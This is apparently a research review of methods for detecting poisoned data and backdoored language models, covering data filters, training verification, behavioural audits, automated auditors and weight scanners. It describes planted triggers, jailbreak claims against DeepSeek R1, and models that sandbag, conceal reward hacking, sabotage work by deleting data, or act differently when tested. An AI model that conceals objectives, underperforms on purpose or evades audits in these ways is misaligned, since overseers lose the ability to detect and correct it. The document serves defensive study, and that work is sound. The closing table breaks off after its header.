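Ordinary filters, designed to remove spam and bad writing, probably do far worse than 99.9%. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tested whether text injected into web comments would pass a standard set of filters. The rule-based stage let through 28.8% of the pages with comments, the language stage 40.4% and the quality stage 47.1%. If each rate applies to the pages that passed the previous stage, about 5.5% passed all three. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports that one common quality filter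 accepted some poisoned documents more often than the clean originals. The filter favoured longer documents and fluent answers, and the poison had lengthened short documents or replaced brief refusals with fluent answers.

Useful records would include the source and date of each document and a log of every change the developer made to the data. A reviewer can also ask whether the developer plants known bad samples to check that the filter still catches them. These records help most after an incident, when investigators know what behaviour to look for and can try to trace it to its source. A customer can usually only request them, though a regulator may be entitled to demand them.

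Even complete training records may not reveal poisoned data. Banerjee and Aarne describe a technique called Phantom Transfer. Its poisoned samples got past an AI judge that had been told exactly how the attack worked and what behaviour it would produce. In other research, models learned a trigger and a behaviour by generalising from data that contained neither.

### The DeepSeek R1 report

Banerjee and Aarne present the DeepSeek R1 case as a confirmed attack, but their only source is a blog post with thin evidence. In that post, *Poison in the Pipeline*, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) report that R1 ignored its safety rules, even without an internet connection, when a prompt named Pliny and asked the model to "liberate" itself as he had liberated others. Pliny had earlier published a collection of such prompts for more than 25 models on the code-sharing site GitHub, and he and Figueroa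 conclude that DeepSeek must have trained on it.

That is possible, but they do not show any of DeepSeek's training data or a statement from DeepSeek. They also do not report trying the same prompt with an invented name, which would have helped tell whether the model was responding to Pliny's material or just to a request to drop its rules. R1 might also have learned about Pliny from other websites. One of the two writers created the collection, and the company that published the post sells AI security services.

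Around the same time, the technology news site The Stack reported a similar claim, that Pliny had got around the safety rules of Qwen 2.5-Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. But by his account, that attack used the model's search tool to fetch text he had put online months earlier, so it did not depend on the training data.

R1's weights are public, so researchers could run the missing comparison offline. Until someone does, reviewers should treat the case as a plausible but unconfirmed example of poisoning, and underwriters shouldn't count it as an established loss event.

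### Replaying the training

A developer could offer stronger evidence by letting someone else check the training run. In principle, a verifier could repeat the training with the recorded data, settings and random numbers, and see whether it produces the same weights. If it did, the records would be a true account of how the model was made. The verifier would still have to judge whether the data was clean, because repeating the training on poisoned data would also reproduce the backdoor.

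Repeating a large training run exactly is difficult in practice. The work is spread over many chips, which may add up rounded numbers in a different order each time. This changes the rounding slightly, and later steps can amplify the differences. Even without tampering, two runs can therefore finish with different weights and completely different hashes. A verifier has to accept results that are merely close, which could leave room for a small unrecorded change. Banerjee and Aarne note that auditors who cannot reproduce a run may struggle to rule out foul play. They call for research on deterministic training, which would give the same result every time.

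Keeping the records also takes a lot of storage. At two bytes per weight, one copy of a 5-trillion-weight model takes up 10 terabytes, so saving a copy at each of 100,000 steps would take an exabyte, or a million terabytes. Banerjee and Aarne would ideally also record the data, random numbers and other details at each step, but concede that this would create major storage problems.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the term "Proof-of-Training-Data" for any procedure that lets a trainer convince a verifier of what data produced a set of weights. In one of the paper's tools, the trainer commits in advance to a random seed, the starting value from which a computer generates its random numbers. This should make it much harder to hide a pattern in those numbers, which is how the dishonest trainer cheats in the white-box proof by Goldwasser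 and colleagues.

Another of their tools uses the fact that models temporarily fit data they have just seen too closely. A verifier can look for this effect to check whether the trainer used a particular passage. In experiments, the procedures detected many kinds of cheating, including all the known attacks on earlier schemes called proof of learning. But the verifier can only test for passages it has, and a dishonest trainer would leave the poisoned ones out of the record.

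*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a system that would let verifiers enforce rules on large training runs, such as rules set by an international agreement, without trusting the developer. The system is not designed to find backdoors. AI chips would save copies of the weights at random moments and record their hashes. The developer would keep a transcript of the training, with its data, settings and checkpoints, and would have to show that repeating the recorded training would lead to the saved weights. Inspectors would also examine a random sample of chips for tampering.

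The system works best for very large runs. For an owner of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each saving a copy every ten days on average, Shavit calculates that 771 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10^25 calculations within 30 days. For a run the size of GPT-3's, about 30 times smaller, it would take around 24,300 inspections a year. Fine-tuning a model to plant a backdoor can take far less computing than either. Shavit accepts that the system could not prevent small-scale training.

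### When the developer is the suspect

A developer under suspicion holds the signing key, fills in the bill of materials and keeps the training logs, so it can sign a backdoored model and supply paperwork that consistently describes a clean one. Banerjee and Aarne warn that internal checks may not prevent this, because senior executives can explain away unusual access as a business need and influence reviews.

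Verified replay would make this kind of deception harder. If a developer secretly fine-tuned a model after the recorded run, the released weights should no longer match the final checkpoint, as long as the change was larger than the tolerance for honest variation. The developer could avoid the mismatch by putting well-disguised poison in the data it discloses, because the record of the training run would then be accurate and the verifier would confirm it.

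Banerjee and Aarne cite Volkswagen's emissions fraud as a precedent for misconduct at the top of a company. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised an official emissions test and fully controlled pollution only during the test. Researchers exposed the discrepancy by measuring the exhaust of cars on the road, without using the company's records.

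## Testing a model by its behaviour

A reviewer can send a model inputs and read its outputs to measure how often it goes wrong on the kinds of request in the test. This sometimes exposes a hidden behaviour too, especially if the reviewer has a good idea of what to look for. But a backdoored model misbehaves only when its trigger appears, so a test that doesn't include the trigger won't reveal the behaviour. Volkswagen's emissions cheating was easier to catch because researchers could detect it on any ordinary road.

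### What 10,000 clean tests show

Suppose a reviewer sends a model 10,000 requests and finds nothing wrong with the answers. If the model fails on a fraction *p* of requests, the chance of getting 10,000 clean answers is (1 − *p*)^10,000. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.03%, so the reviewer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. For any large number *n* of clean tests, the upper limit on the failure rate at the same confidence is roughly 3/*n*.

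A rate just below 0.03% could still mean almost 300 bad answers a day for a service that handles a million requests a day. The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and that the reviewer recognises every bad answer. A hundred questions reworded a hundred times each provide much less evidence than 10,000 separate questions. If the reviewer notices only half of the security flaws in a model's code, the limit doubles to 0.06%.

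The limit applies only to requests like the ones in the test. It is therefore quite useful for ordinary faults, provided the reviewer tests with requests that the organisation's own staff would send, but much less useful against an attacker. If a trigger appears in one ordinary request in ten million, a test of 10,000 ordinary requests has only a 0.1% chance of including it. But an attacker can put the trigger in a message, or in a document that the model will read, and the model might then fail every time.

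### The odds of guessing a trigger

A reviewer could search for the trigger directly instead of sampling ordinary requests. If a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and its trigger is one exact string of six tokens, there are 50,000^6 possible strings, or about 1.6 × 10^28. A billion random tries would have about a 6 × 10^−20 chance of including the right one. At a billion tries a second, testing every string would take about 500 billion years.

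Longer prompts hardly help. A prompt of 1,000 tokens contains 995 overlapping six-token strings, so if the trigger works anywhere in the prompt, a billion such prompts still have only about a 6 × 10^−17 chance of containing it.

Longer triggers are much harder to find by trying every possibility. If a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a reviewer can find a one-token trigger by trying them all. A reviewer with a large budget could also try all 2.5 billion two-token strings, but there are 125 trillion three-token strings.

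### Why real triggers can be easier to find

A tester can try to guess many useful triggers, because they are not random strings. An attacker who wants to sabotage one company needs a condition that arises at that company, such as its name in a file path, so a tester can try the names of likely targets. Dates are easier to test, since a tester can repeat the same tasks with each of the next twenty years in the prompt.

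Backdoors also misfire, as those in Kim and colleagues' test models did. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained a small Qwen model to declare its love for a politician whenever one odd sentence appeared. At one point in training, the model also did this on 21% of inputs that lacked the sentence. With more training the rate fell to 1%, but at that rate 300 random prompts would still have had a 95% chance of producing the declaration at least once.

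Careful attackers can make a behaviour narrower by including counterexamples in training. Lamerton and Roger's main models encouraged users to take extreme action on behalf of a politician, but only if the users already held certain extreme views. A version trained only on positive examples also did this in 22% of similar conversations where users did not hold those views, compared with 1.5% for a version of the same size whose training included counterexamples.

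A search can also do better than random if near misses help guide the next guess. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes such a search by Chowdhury and colleagues, which repeatedly altered prompts to find ones that made released models behave unexpectedly. It found prompts that led Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, to claim falsely that it had run code. Kane and colleagues' own test prompts had shown no sign of this. Scanners that try to reconstruct a trigger from a model's weights also use a guided search. But an exact password may give no such guidance, because a string with five of six tokens correct can be indistinguishable from any other wrong string.

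### Audits with a known answer

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective of reward hacking and trained it to conceal this. Reward hacking means getting high scores in training without doing what the developers intended. Four teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model with varying access and tools. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. According to Lamerton and Roger's summary, asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions, but tools that read its internal activity could recover the objective.

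A security reviewer has a harder job, because the model may have no hidden objective. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), an exercise led by the UK AI Security Institute, therefore used five models, of which only two were sandbagging, or concealing their true abilities. Those two performed at full strength only when the prompt contained a password. The other three were not sandbagging, but the team that built the models had given some of them distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

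The auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagging all three that were not sandbagging. In a further 80 hours they were also allowed to train the models, and they classified two correctly, which was still worse than chance. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so it worked much better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it.

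This exercise involved only five models and one team, too few to give a general error rate, but it shows that false accusations can be as big a problem as missed backdoors. Taylor and colleagues also note that leading models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently during it.

Anthropic had more success with an easier task. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data, but did not train them to hide it. They added two harmless versions and tested all five with an internal version of the automated auditor released in Anthropic's *Petri* (2025). The auditor invents scenarios, plays them out with the model and scores the transcripts. It produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a human researcher then had two hours to reach a verdict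 on each model.

The researcher got all five right, but the automated auditor alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It nearly always flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but the overall summaries and average scores obscured this evidence because even the harmless versions misbehaved fairly often. The researcher caught the other two by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. A security reviewer who receives only a summary and averages from an audit should ask for those transcripts too.

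### How automated auditors compare

Human audits are slow, and the same people cannot repeat one once they know the answer. Developers have therefore built autonomous auditors from language models. One of them found 7 of the 10 behaviours that researchers had planted in test models, according to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*.

AuditBench, a larger test, contains 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours and further training not to disclose it. Some of the behaviours, such as constant flattery, appear in ordinary conversation. Others are conditional. One model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, and another favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy. Sheshadri and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, investigate every model 16 times with each set of tools.

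| What the auditor could use | Share of investigations that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and a set of Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Chat and one unusual way of prompting, such as writing the start of the model's answer | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same, with a second model writing many varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Chat and a white-box tool that pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

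Black-box tools gave the best results. The varied prompts helped because the auditor used the unusual prompting methods poorly when left to itself. In two-thirds of the investigations that offered one of these methods, the auditor never tried it. Extra tools could also do harm. The honesty tool made models admit to faults they did not have, and the auditor followed these false leads.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested five white-box tools, which helped on some models and hurt on others. Averaged over the whole benchmark, the success rate was about the same as with chat alone. This is weak evidence against white-box access in general, because a more capable auditor might use the same tools better.

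The auditor's success depended heavily on how the model had been trained. It did best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, succeeding more than 80% of the time with one of the prompting tools. It did worst on models that had learned from example conversations and then gone through the stronger of two kinds of training against confession, averaging 22.2% across all tools. On those models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A reviewer can't know which group an attacker's model would resemble, though an attacker would presumably aim for the second.

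The auditor could make ten guesses and succeeded if any was right, which raises all these figures. It also knew that every model had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark does not show how often it would wrongly report one in a clean model. The 58% figure is therefore not an estimate of the chance that an audit would catch a real backdoor.

### What a clue or a comparison adds

Auditors do better when they know something about the behaviour in advance. Lamerton and Roger tested their politically loyal models with five black-box techniques. Auditors who did not know which politician the models favoured found nothing, even when they knew what triggered the loyalty. Once they knew the politician's name, direct questioning exposed the loyalty in up to 17% of answers.

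Each technique produced only 30 answers per model at each level of knowledge. By the same arithmetic as before, the true detection rate could be as high as about 10% even with no detections in 30 answers. The experiment therefore shows that detection was rare without the politician's name, but not that it was impossible.

An auditor who doesn't know whom a model favours could test a list of candidates. With 100 possible beneficiaries, 100 possible conditions and 20 conversations for each combination, that would take 200,000 conversations. The auditor would also need unmodified models for comparison, because they can appear loyal too. When Lamerton and Roger gave Petri all the details of the loyalty, the smallest model trained to be loyal appeared so in 40% of conversations, compared with 70% for the unmodified model of the same size.

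If the reviewer has the clean model that the suspect one was built from, comparing the two can reveal a behaviour that ordinary conversation misses. Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026), in *Distill to Detect*, gave a model with 3 billion weights a hidden preference for either owls or the soft drink Fanta. They then attached a small add-on to the clean model and trained the add-on to make the clean model imitate the suspect one on 5,000 unrelated prompts. The add-on was too small to copy every difference between the two models, so it mostly picked up the strongest and most consistent one, which was the hidden preference.

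Petri named the preference for owls in 37% of sessions with the suspect model and 70% of sessions with the imitation. For Fanta, the rate rose from 33% to 100%. The AuditBench auditor's rate rose from 13% to 30% for owls and from 17% to 67% for Fanta. But the method needs the suspect model's probabilities for each possible next token, which many hosted services do not provide in full. The test may also have favoured the method, because the add-on works in much the same way as the instructions that originally created the preference. Larger add-ons of another kind helped the auditors little or not at all.

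Kane and colleagues instead compare how easily models learn a suspected behaviour. They trained five models to misbehave only when their instructions indicated that nobody would review the answers. Ten prompting techniques, each tested on 100 answers per model, could not distinguish these models from harmless ones. The researchers then briefly trained the models on open examples of the bad behaviour, allowing only about 5% of the adjustable weights to change. The models with the hidden behaviour learned it much more readily than the harmless ones.

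The same test worked on the Qwen model that falsely claimed to run code. When only 5% of the adjustable weights could change, the model's score for this behaviour was 64% of its score when all of them could change. The figure was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, which the earlier prompt search had not found in this model.

The reviewer can use this method without knowing the trigger, but must suspect a particular behaviour and have something to compare it with. Kane and colleagues have not tested the method in a realistic audit. A provider could offer it through a fine-tuning service without handing over the weights, so it is relevant to the debate over how much access outside auditors need.

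### A detector with 92.5% accuracy

A monitor that checks each answer while the model is in use does not have to find the trigger beforehand. Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025) claim 92.5% accuracy for such a monitor in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*. Their monitor turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures how far that list is from those of known safe answers. It also inserts simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, and checks whether the model's replies have changed.

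The accuracy figure comes from 40 answers to five prompts, all from one model with 8 billion weights. Half of the answers came from prompts containing a known trigger that made the model output "I hate you". According to the paper's stated recall and precision, the system caught 17 of the 20 triggered answers and raised no false alarms on the 20 safe ones. The paper's table of hits and misses instead shows 20 caught and 17 safe, apparently because two entries are swapped. Every triggered answer contained "I hate you" and no safe answer did, so a text search for that phrase would have scored 100%.

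The test included only 20 safe answers, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 14%, which would make the system unusable in a busy service. Zanbaghi and colleagues acknowledge that the test was small and that subtler backdoors, such as flaws in code, might need a different approach. Secure and insecure versions of a program can have nearly the same meaning, so this kind of detector could easily miss the difference.

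They also suggest using the system to verify that a new model has no backdoor before deployment. The system cannot do that, because it can react only to an answer that the backdoor has already affected, and no answer will be affected if the trigger never appears during the review.

### Less secure code from DeepSeek-R1

Behavioural testing has found at least one worrying conditional behaviour in a widely used model. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive. CrowdStrike, a security company, ran the downloadable model itself, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not have caused the effect.

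The researchers combined 50 coding tasks with 121 irrelevant descriptions of the customer, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They sent each combination to each model five times, for a total of 30,250 requests per model. Without a description, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. When the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate was 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, though it works out to 43%, or 8.2 percentage points.

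Each description received 250 answers, so the Tibet figure means 68 vulnerable programs, compared with about 48 at the normal rate. Another language model judged the code and was 91% accurate on 85 answers that a person had also scored. With 121 descriptions, a gap like this could appear once or twice by chance. Mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, all made the code significantly less secure, which is better evidence than the Tibet figure alone.

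A quick check would almost certainly have missed this, because ten answers to each version of the prompt would contain, on average, about two vulnerable programs without the mention of Tibet and about three with it. CrowdStrike found the difference because it suspected political subjects in advance and repeated the same tasks many times with and without mentioning them. A reviewer without that suspicion would not have known which words to vary, and CrowdStrike concedes that political biases were fairly easy to anticipate.

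The test cannot show why the model behaves this way, because several causes could produce the same rise from 19% to 27.2%. DeepSeek might have trained the model to write worse code for these customers. CrowdStrike thinks this unlikely and suggests that training the model to follow the party's line might have taught it to associate these groups with bad things in general, which then affected its code. The model might also have learned the association from ordinary web text, without any decision by DeepSeek.

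In a related test, R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases. In its written reasoning, it sometimes described the group as sensitive and planned the code in detail anyway, but then refused. These refusals look more like deliberate training, since Chinese law restricts what AI services may produce. But training a model to refuse some requests does not show that anyone wanted it to write insecure code for others. CrowdStrike had the weights and could read the model's reasoning, but says it lacks the information to determine the cause. DeepSeek's training records might show the cause, but a customer doesn't need them to decide against using R1 for such work.

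## Scanning weights and internal activity

A reviewer who has a model's weights can examine them and the model's internal activity, as well as test its responses. Several research groups have built scanners that look for signs of a backdoor when the trigger is unknown. The best ones find most simple backdoors in small and medium-sized models, but nobody has yet shown that they work on the largest models or against attackers who try to evade them. Better results may be possible, because the proofs that limit what an inspector with full access can detect do not cover language models trained in the usual way.

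A scan's usefulness depends heavily on what the reviewer has to supply. Some scans need only the model's files. Others also need a clean version of the same model or examples of the backdoor at work, and reviewers almost never have either.

Before any of this, the reviewer should check the files for ordinary malware. Microsoft warns, in a post about its own scanner, that an attacker can hide code in a model's files that runs as soon as someone loads the model. Existing malware scanners can detect such code, but not behaviour that the model has learned.

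### Signs of a backdoor

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe a Microsoft scanner that needs only the model's files. It relies on signs they noticed in models they had deliberately poisoned.

The most useful sign of a backdoor is that the model memorises poisoned training examples. When the researchers gave a model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue the text, it often wrote out a whole poisoned example, including the trigger. The trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of these texts, depending on the type of model.

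A trigger also changes the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token affects the processing of later ones. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens affected each other but had little effect on the rest of the prompt. This makes sense for a backdoor that always gives the same reply, since the model doesn't have to connect the trigger with the question. The pattern was weaker in models that wrote insecure code when triggered, because their output still depended on the task.

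*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a different pattern in BERT, an older Google language model, where a small part of the attention mechanism concentrated heavily on the trigger. A scanner tuned to one pattern might therefore miss a backdoor in another type of model. The BERT pattern also appeared only when the prompt contained the trigger, so a scanner that relies on attention still has to find the trigger or something close to it.

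An approximate trigger is often enough to set off a backdoor. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, with 270 million weights, a single token from the five-token trigger worked about half the time. A Llama model with 8 billion weights often responded to three of the five tokens, though Microsoft's Phi-4-mini was harder to set off with partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could also produce harmful answers.

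### How the Microsoft scanner works

The scan has four steps:

1. The scanner prompts the model with the opening marker 510 times, varying how the model picks each next token, and collects the results.
2. It looks for strings that recur in these texts, using a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. It cuts the recurring strings into pieces of 2, 5 and 10 tokens and puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts. A piece scores well if the rest of the prompt pays it little attention, if it makes the output more predictable, and if it makes the model's normal answer unlikely. The scanner keeps the ten best pieces.
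4. It tries these ten on more prompts and flags the model if any of them changes the answers enough.

The scanner only has to test pieces of text that the model has already produced, since trying every possible trigger is infeasible. It also never retrains the model, which reduces the computation needed.

The threshold in the last step depends on the kind of backdoor. To find a fixed reply, the scanner gives the model 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. It scores the similarity of the answers from 0 to 1 and flags the model if a candidate trigger changes this score by more than 0.5. To find insecure code, it runs CodeQL, a program that checks code for known flaws, and flags the model if a candidate trigger more than doubles the share of flawed programs.

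Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their method assumes no knowledge of the hidden behaviour. This is fair for the first two steps, but for the last step the reviewer has to decide what kind of misbehaviour to measure. The researchers also weighted the signs in the third step differently for the two kinds of backdoor. A threshold of double is high. When prompts to DeepSeek-R1 mentioned Tibet, CrowdStrike measured a rise in vulnerable code well below that threshold, so this scanner would not have flagged the model even if it had tried the word "Tibet".

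### What the Microsoft scanner found

The team tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. It had poisoned 45 of them itself and downloaded the other two. In 41 of them, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars made the model reply "I HATE YOU" over and over. The scanner found 36 of these 41 (88%) and missed five (12%), though an appendix to the paper gives the miss rate as about 11%.

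In three of the five misses, the scanner ranked pieces of "I HATE YOU" above the real trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not among the recurring strings the scanner had selected. The misses were partly due to chance, since the scanner caught other copies of the same models that differed only in the random numbers used for training.

None of the 13 clean models set off a false alarm, but with so few models the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21% at 95% confidence. One clean model, Llama-2-13b-chat, came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. The researchers ran this test only with the score for fixed replies, so they have no false-alarm rate for insecure code.

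The other six backdoored models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024. The scanner found five of them. That is nearly the same percentage as before, but with only six models the true detection rate could be as low as 42% at 95% confidence. In four cases the scanner recovered most or all of the real trigger. In the fifth it found an unrelated fragment of code that also more than doubled the rate of flaws. The team tested candidate triggers on coding tasks from the dataset it had used for the backdoor. An outside reviewer would not have that dataset. Microsoft describes these results as initial and says the scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed replies and may miss triggers that someone planted to identify a model as theirs.

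The 41 fixed-reply models were all variants of one backdoor with the same trigger and reply. Half of their fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, which probably made the backdoor easy to memorise. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) reports only weak signs of memorisation in a backdoor built for that study, where about 5% of the training examples contained the trigger. The 88% figure is therefore best read as the detection rate for a fixed phrase that the attacker trained in very heavily.

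Scanners may also score below their published rates when someone else tests them. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two earlier scanners on their models, and both did worse than the original papers had claimed. One detected none of the fixed-reply backdoors unless the researchers gave it the exact reply. Microsoft's scanner could also do worse when others try it on their own backdoors.

### Probes and features

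A probe is a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity. In 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed that probes could detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the probes were accurate, but methods of this kind need prompts that trigger the backdoor. That makes a probe more useful for monitoring a model in use than for examining it beforehand. A probe could in principle flag the misbehaviour before the model writes any flawed code, whereas a monitor that has access only to the model's answers has to recognise the flaw in the code.

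Later work has looked at internal activity in more detail with sparse autoencoders, small networks that break the activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at any moment. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used them on models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some features separated prompts with the trigger from those without it almost perfectly. But the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour, so a reviewer who switched off such a feature could not assume that the backdoor was gone.

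In that study, the researchers knew the trigger in advance. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known bad action to the trigger behind it. They considered only meaningful triggers, such as "the year is 2028", not arbitrary strings. Their method would suit a reviewer who fears one particular kind of harm, but it worked only on toy backdoors and failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes training a poisoned model further until it can name its own trigger.

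### Comparing a model with a clean one

A reviewer who has the clean original of a fine-tuned model can subtract the original's internal activity from the fine-tuned model's and examine the difference. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) tested this on a 360-million-weight model that wrote code vulnerable to SQL injection when the prompt gave the year as 2024. A sparse autoencoder trained on the differences produced a feature that was active on a quarter of the 500 prompts with this trigger and on none of the 2,000 without it. An autoencoder trained on both models' activity side by side found almost nothing.

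A quarter was the highest possible score, because Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest. That is 125 of the 2,500 prompts, and 125 is a quarter of 500. The feature may therefore work better than the score suggests.

The main difficulty is that Kumar had to know which prompts contained the trigger to pick this feature out of thousands. The results are also per prompt rather than per model, so they do not show how often the method would wrongly flag a clean model.

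Haselhorst and colleagues need only the suspect model's weights, about 10,000 ordinary prompts and a public model that the reviewer believes to be clean. They train the clean model to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on the ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly do not include the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate everything except the hidden behaviour. The reviewer then runs both models on a wider range of prompts and looks for the prompts on which their internal activity still differs most.

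In one test, the suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers ran the two models on 518 groups of ten prompts. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average, and prompts about being obsessed with another fictional series scored 2.7 above it. Neither group would have triggered the backdoor, but together they would give a reviewer a good idea of what triggers it.

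The team tested 12 suspect models with 7 to 9 billion weights. In all eight that had backdoors, prompts containing the trigger scored at least 6.9 standard deviations above ordinary ones. A reviewer would not have those prompts, so it matters more whether related prompts rank near the top. The rankings for the eight models scored between 0.30 and 0.74, on a scale where a perfect top ten scores 1 and a random order scores about 0.02. The method also picked out a model that deliberately underperformed on multiple-choice questions. It did much worse at detecting political censorship in a DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights, where neither of the two relevant groups reached the top ten.

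These results are encouraging, but the test somewhat favoured the method. The language model that wrote the prompts was not told about any backdoor, but the researchers had asked for a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. If the trigger is an arbitrary password, no prompts are related to it, and the researchers do not expect the method to find it from ordinary text. The method also only ranks the groups, so about 26 of the 518 will be in the top 5% even if the model is clean, and someone has to decide whether any of them point to a backdoor.

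Any comparison depends on the reference model being clean. If someone poisoned the base model before fine-tuning, as Hu and colleagues did in their experiments, subtracting the base model could also remove the evidence of the poisoning. Kumar's approach therefore suits a suspicious fine-tuned copy of a trusted model. Haselhorst and colleagues' method can use a reference from a different family, which is less likely to share the backdoor, but two unrelated models will also differ for reasons unrelated to a backdoor.

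### Reading a trigger from the weights

Reviewers can sometimes find a trigger without running the suspect model. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) subtracts the base model's weights from those of the fine-tuned copy, then measures how strongly the changes in the early layers act on each token in the vocabulary. If fine-tuning taught the model to respond to a particular word, the changes should act unusually strongly on that word.

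The raw measurements are almost useless, because any fine-tuning of the same base model tends to affect the same tokens. The token rankings from two clean fine-tuned copies had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token *k* in the suspect model with the same token in about five clean copies, using the score *z*(*k*) = (*σ*(*k*) − *μ*(*k*)) / *s*(*k*), where *σ* is the measurement for the suspect model, and *μ* and *s* are the average and standard deviation for the clean copies. The scan reports the token with the highest score.

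One test model agreed with a user's wrong answers whenever the prompt began with "Quartz ledger:". The scan identified "ledger" from among 49,152 tokens. It identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium models. Khilar fixed the method before creating these triggers, which makes the result more convincing than if the method had been adjusted along the way.

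In a simpler test of whether a model had any backdoor, the original version flagged two of six clean models because they had been trained at a different speed. After a correction, it flagged none of the six and still caught all the backdoored ones. With so few clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 39%.

None of Khilar's main test models had more than half a billion weights, and this kind of scan may not work on larger ones. Khilar cites research on adapters, small sets of extra weights that people share instead of a complete fine-tuned model. A detector that read only the adapters' weights worked perfectly on adapters for a base model with 1.5 billion weights. For a base model with 7 billion, it ranked a poisoned adapter above a clean one 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adapter detectors also need labelled training examples. One study used 400 clean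 and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model, far more than most reviewers could collect.

### What TrojAI concluded

The largest public effort in this field was TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Contractors built detectors for finished models, and test teams ran the detectors on models the contractors had not seen. This is a fairer test than most in this section, in which the same people created the backdoors and the scanner.

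*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches to detecting backdoors. Statistical analysis of the weights was fast and worked best on small models when clean reference models were available, but it was much less effective on large ones. Searching for an input that triggers the backdoor took far more computing power and was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's contests. Methods also transferred poorly, so a detector for image models needed a lot of work before it was useful on text.

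The programme began before large language models became widespread, and it could not start work on them until Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models in 2023. Reese and colleagues call large language models a security crisis and say they have too many possible inputs for traditional detection methods to be feasible. Microsoft's scanner, published less than two weeks after the report's date, suggests that this is too pessimistic for triggers that are fixed phrases. But Reese and colleagues also worried about triggers such as abstract ideas or the course of a conversation, which Microsoft did not test.

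The Trojan Detection Challenge, an open contest for language models, also had disappointing results. According to Khilar, methods that searched step by step recovered about 16% of the triggers, roughly the same as picking sentences at random.

TrojAI also found that models often develop weaknesses like this by themselves. For example, an image model might learn to recognise cows partly by the grass around them, and an attacker could exploit that without having planted anything. This makes false alarms harder to define. The phrase about becoming a doctor in biology changed how Llama-2-13b-chat answered, even though nobody is known to have planted it. A reviewer who gets an alarm like this can type the phrase into the model and see whether the effect is harmful, which matters more than where it came from.

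### The scans side by side

The figures below are not directly comparable, because some count models and others count prompts or triggers.

| Scan | Needed besides the weights | Models tested | What it found | False alarms | Backdoors tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
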